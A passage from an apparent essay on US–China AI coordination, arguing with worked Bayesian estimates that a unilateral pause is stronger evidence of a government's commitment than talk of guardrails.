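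These agreements show that some coordination is possible, but none of them limits how fast either country develops AI. Requiring a human to approve every missile launch does not stop a laboratory from training a misaligned superintelligence. The safety channel is more relevant, since governments that report accidents to each other may come to similar views of the danger.

Friendly words are also weak evidence of what a government will do. Suppose China thinks there is a 30% chance that the United States would keep to a pause. If a government that meant to keep its word had a 90% chance of talking about guardrails, and one that meant to race had an 80% chance, such talk should raise China's estimate only to about 33%. Stopping work is more convincing because it means giving up progress in the race. If a government that meant to keep its word had a 60% chance of pausing first, and one that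 meant to race had a 10% chance, a pause should raise the estimate from 30% to 72%.
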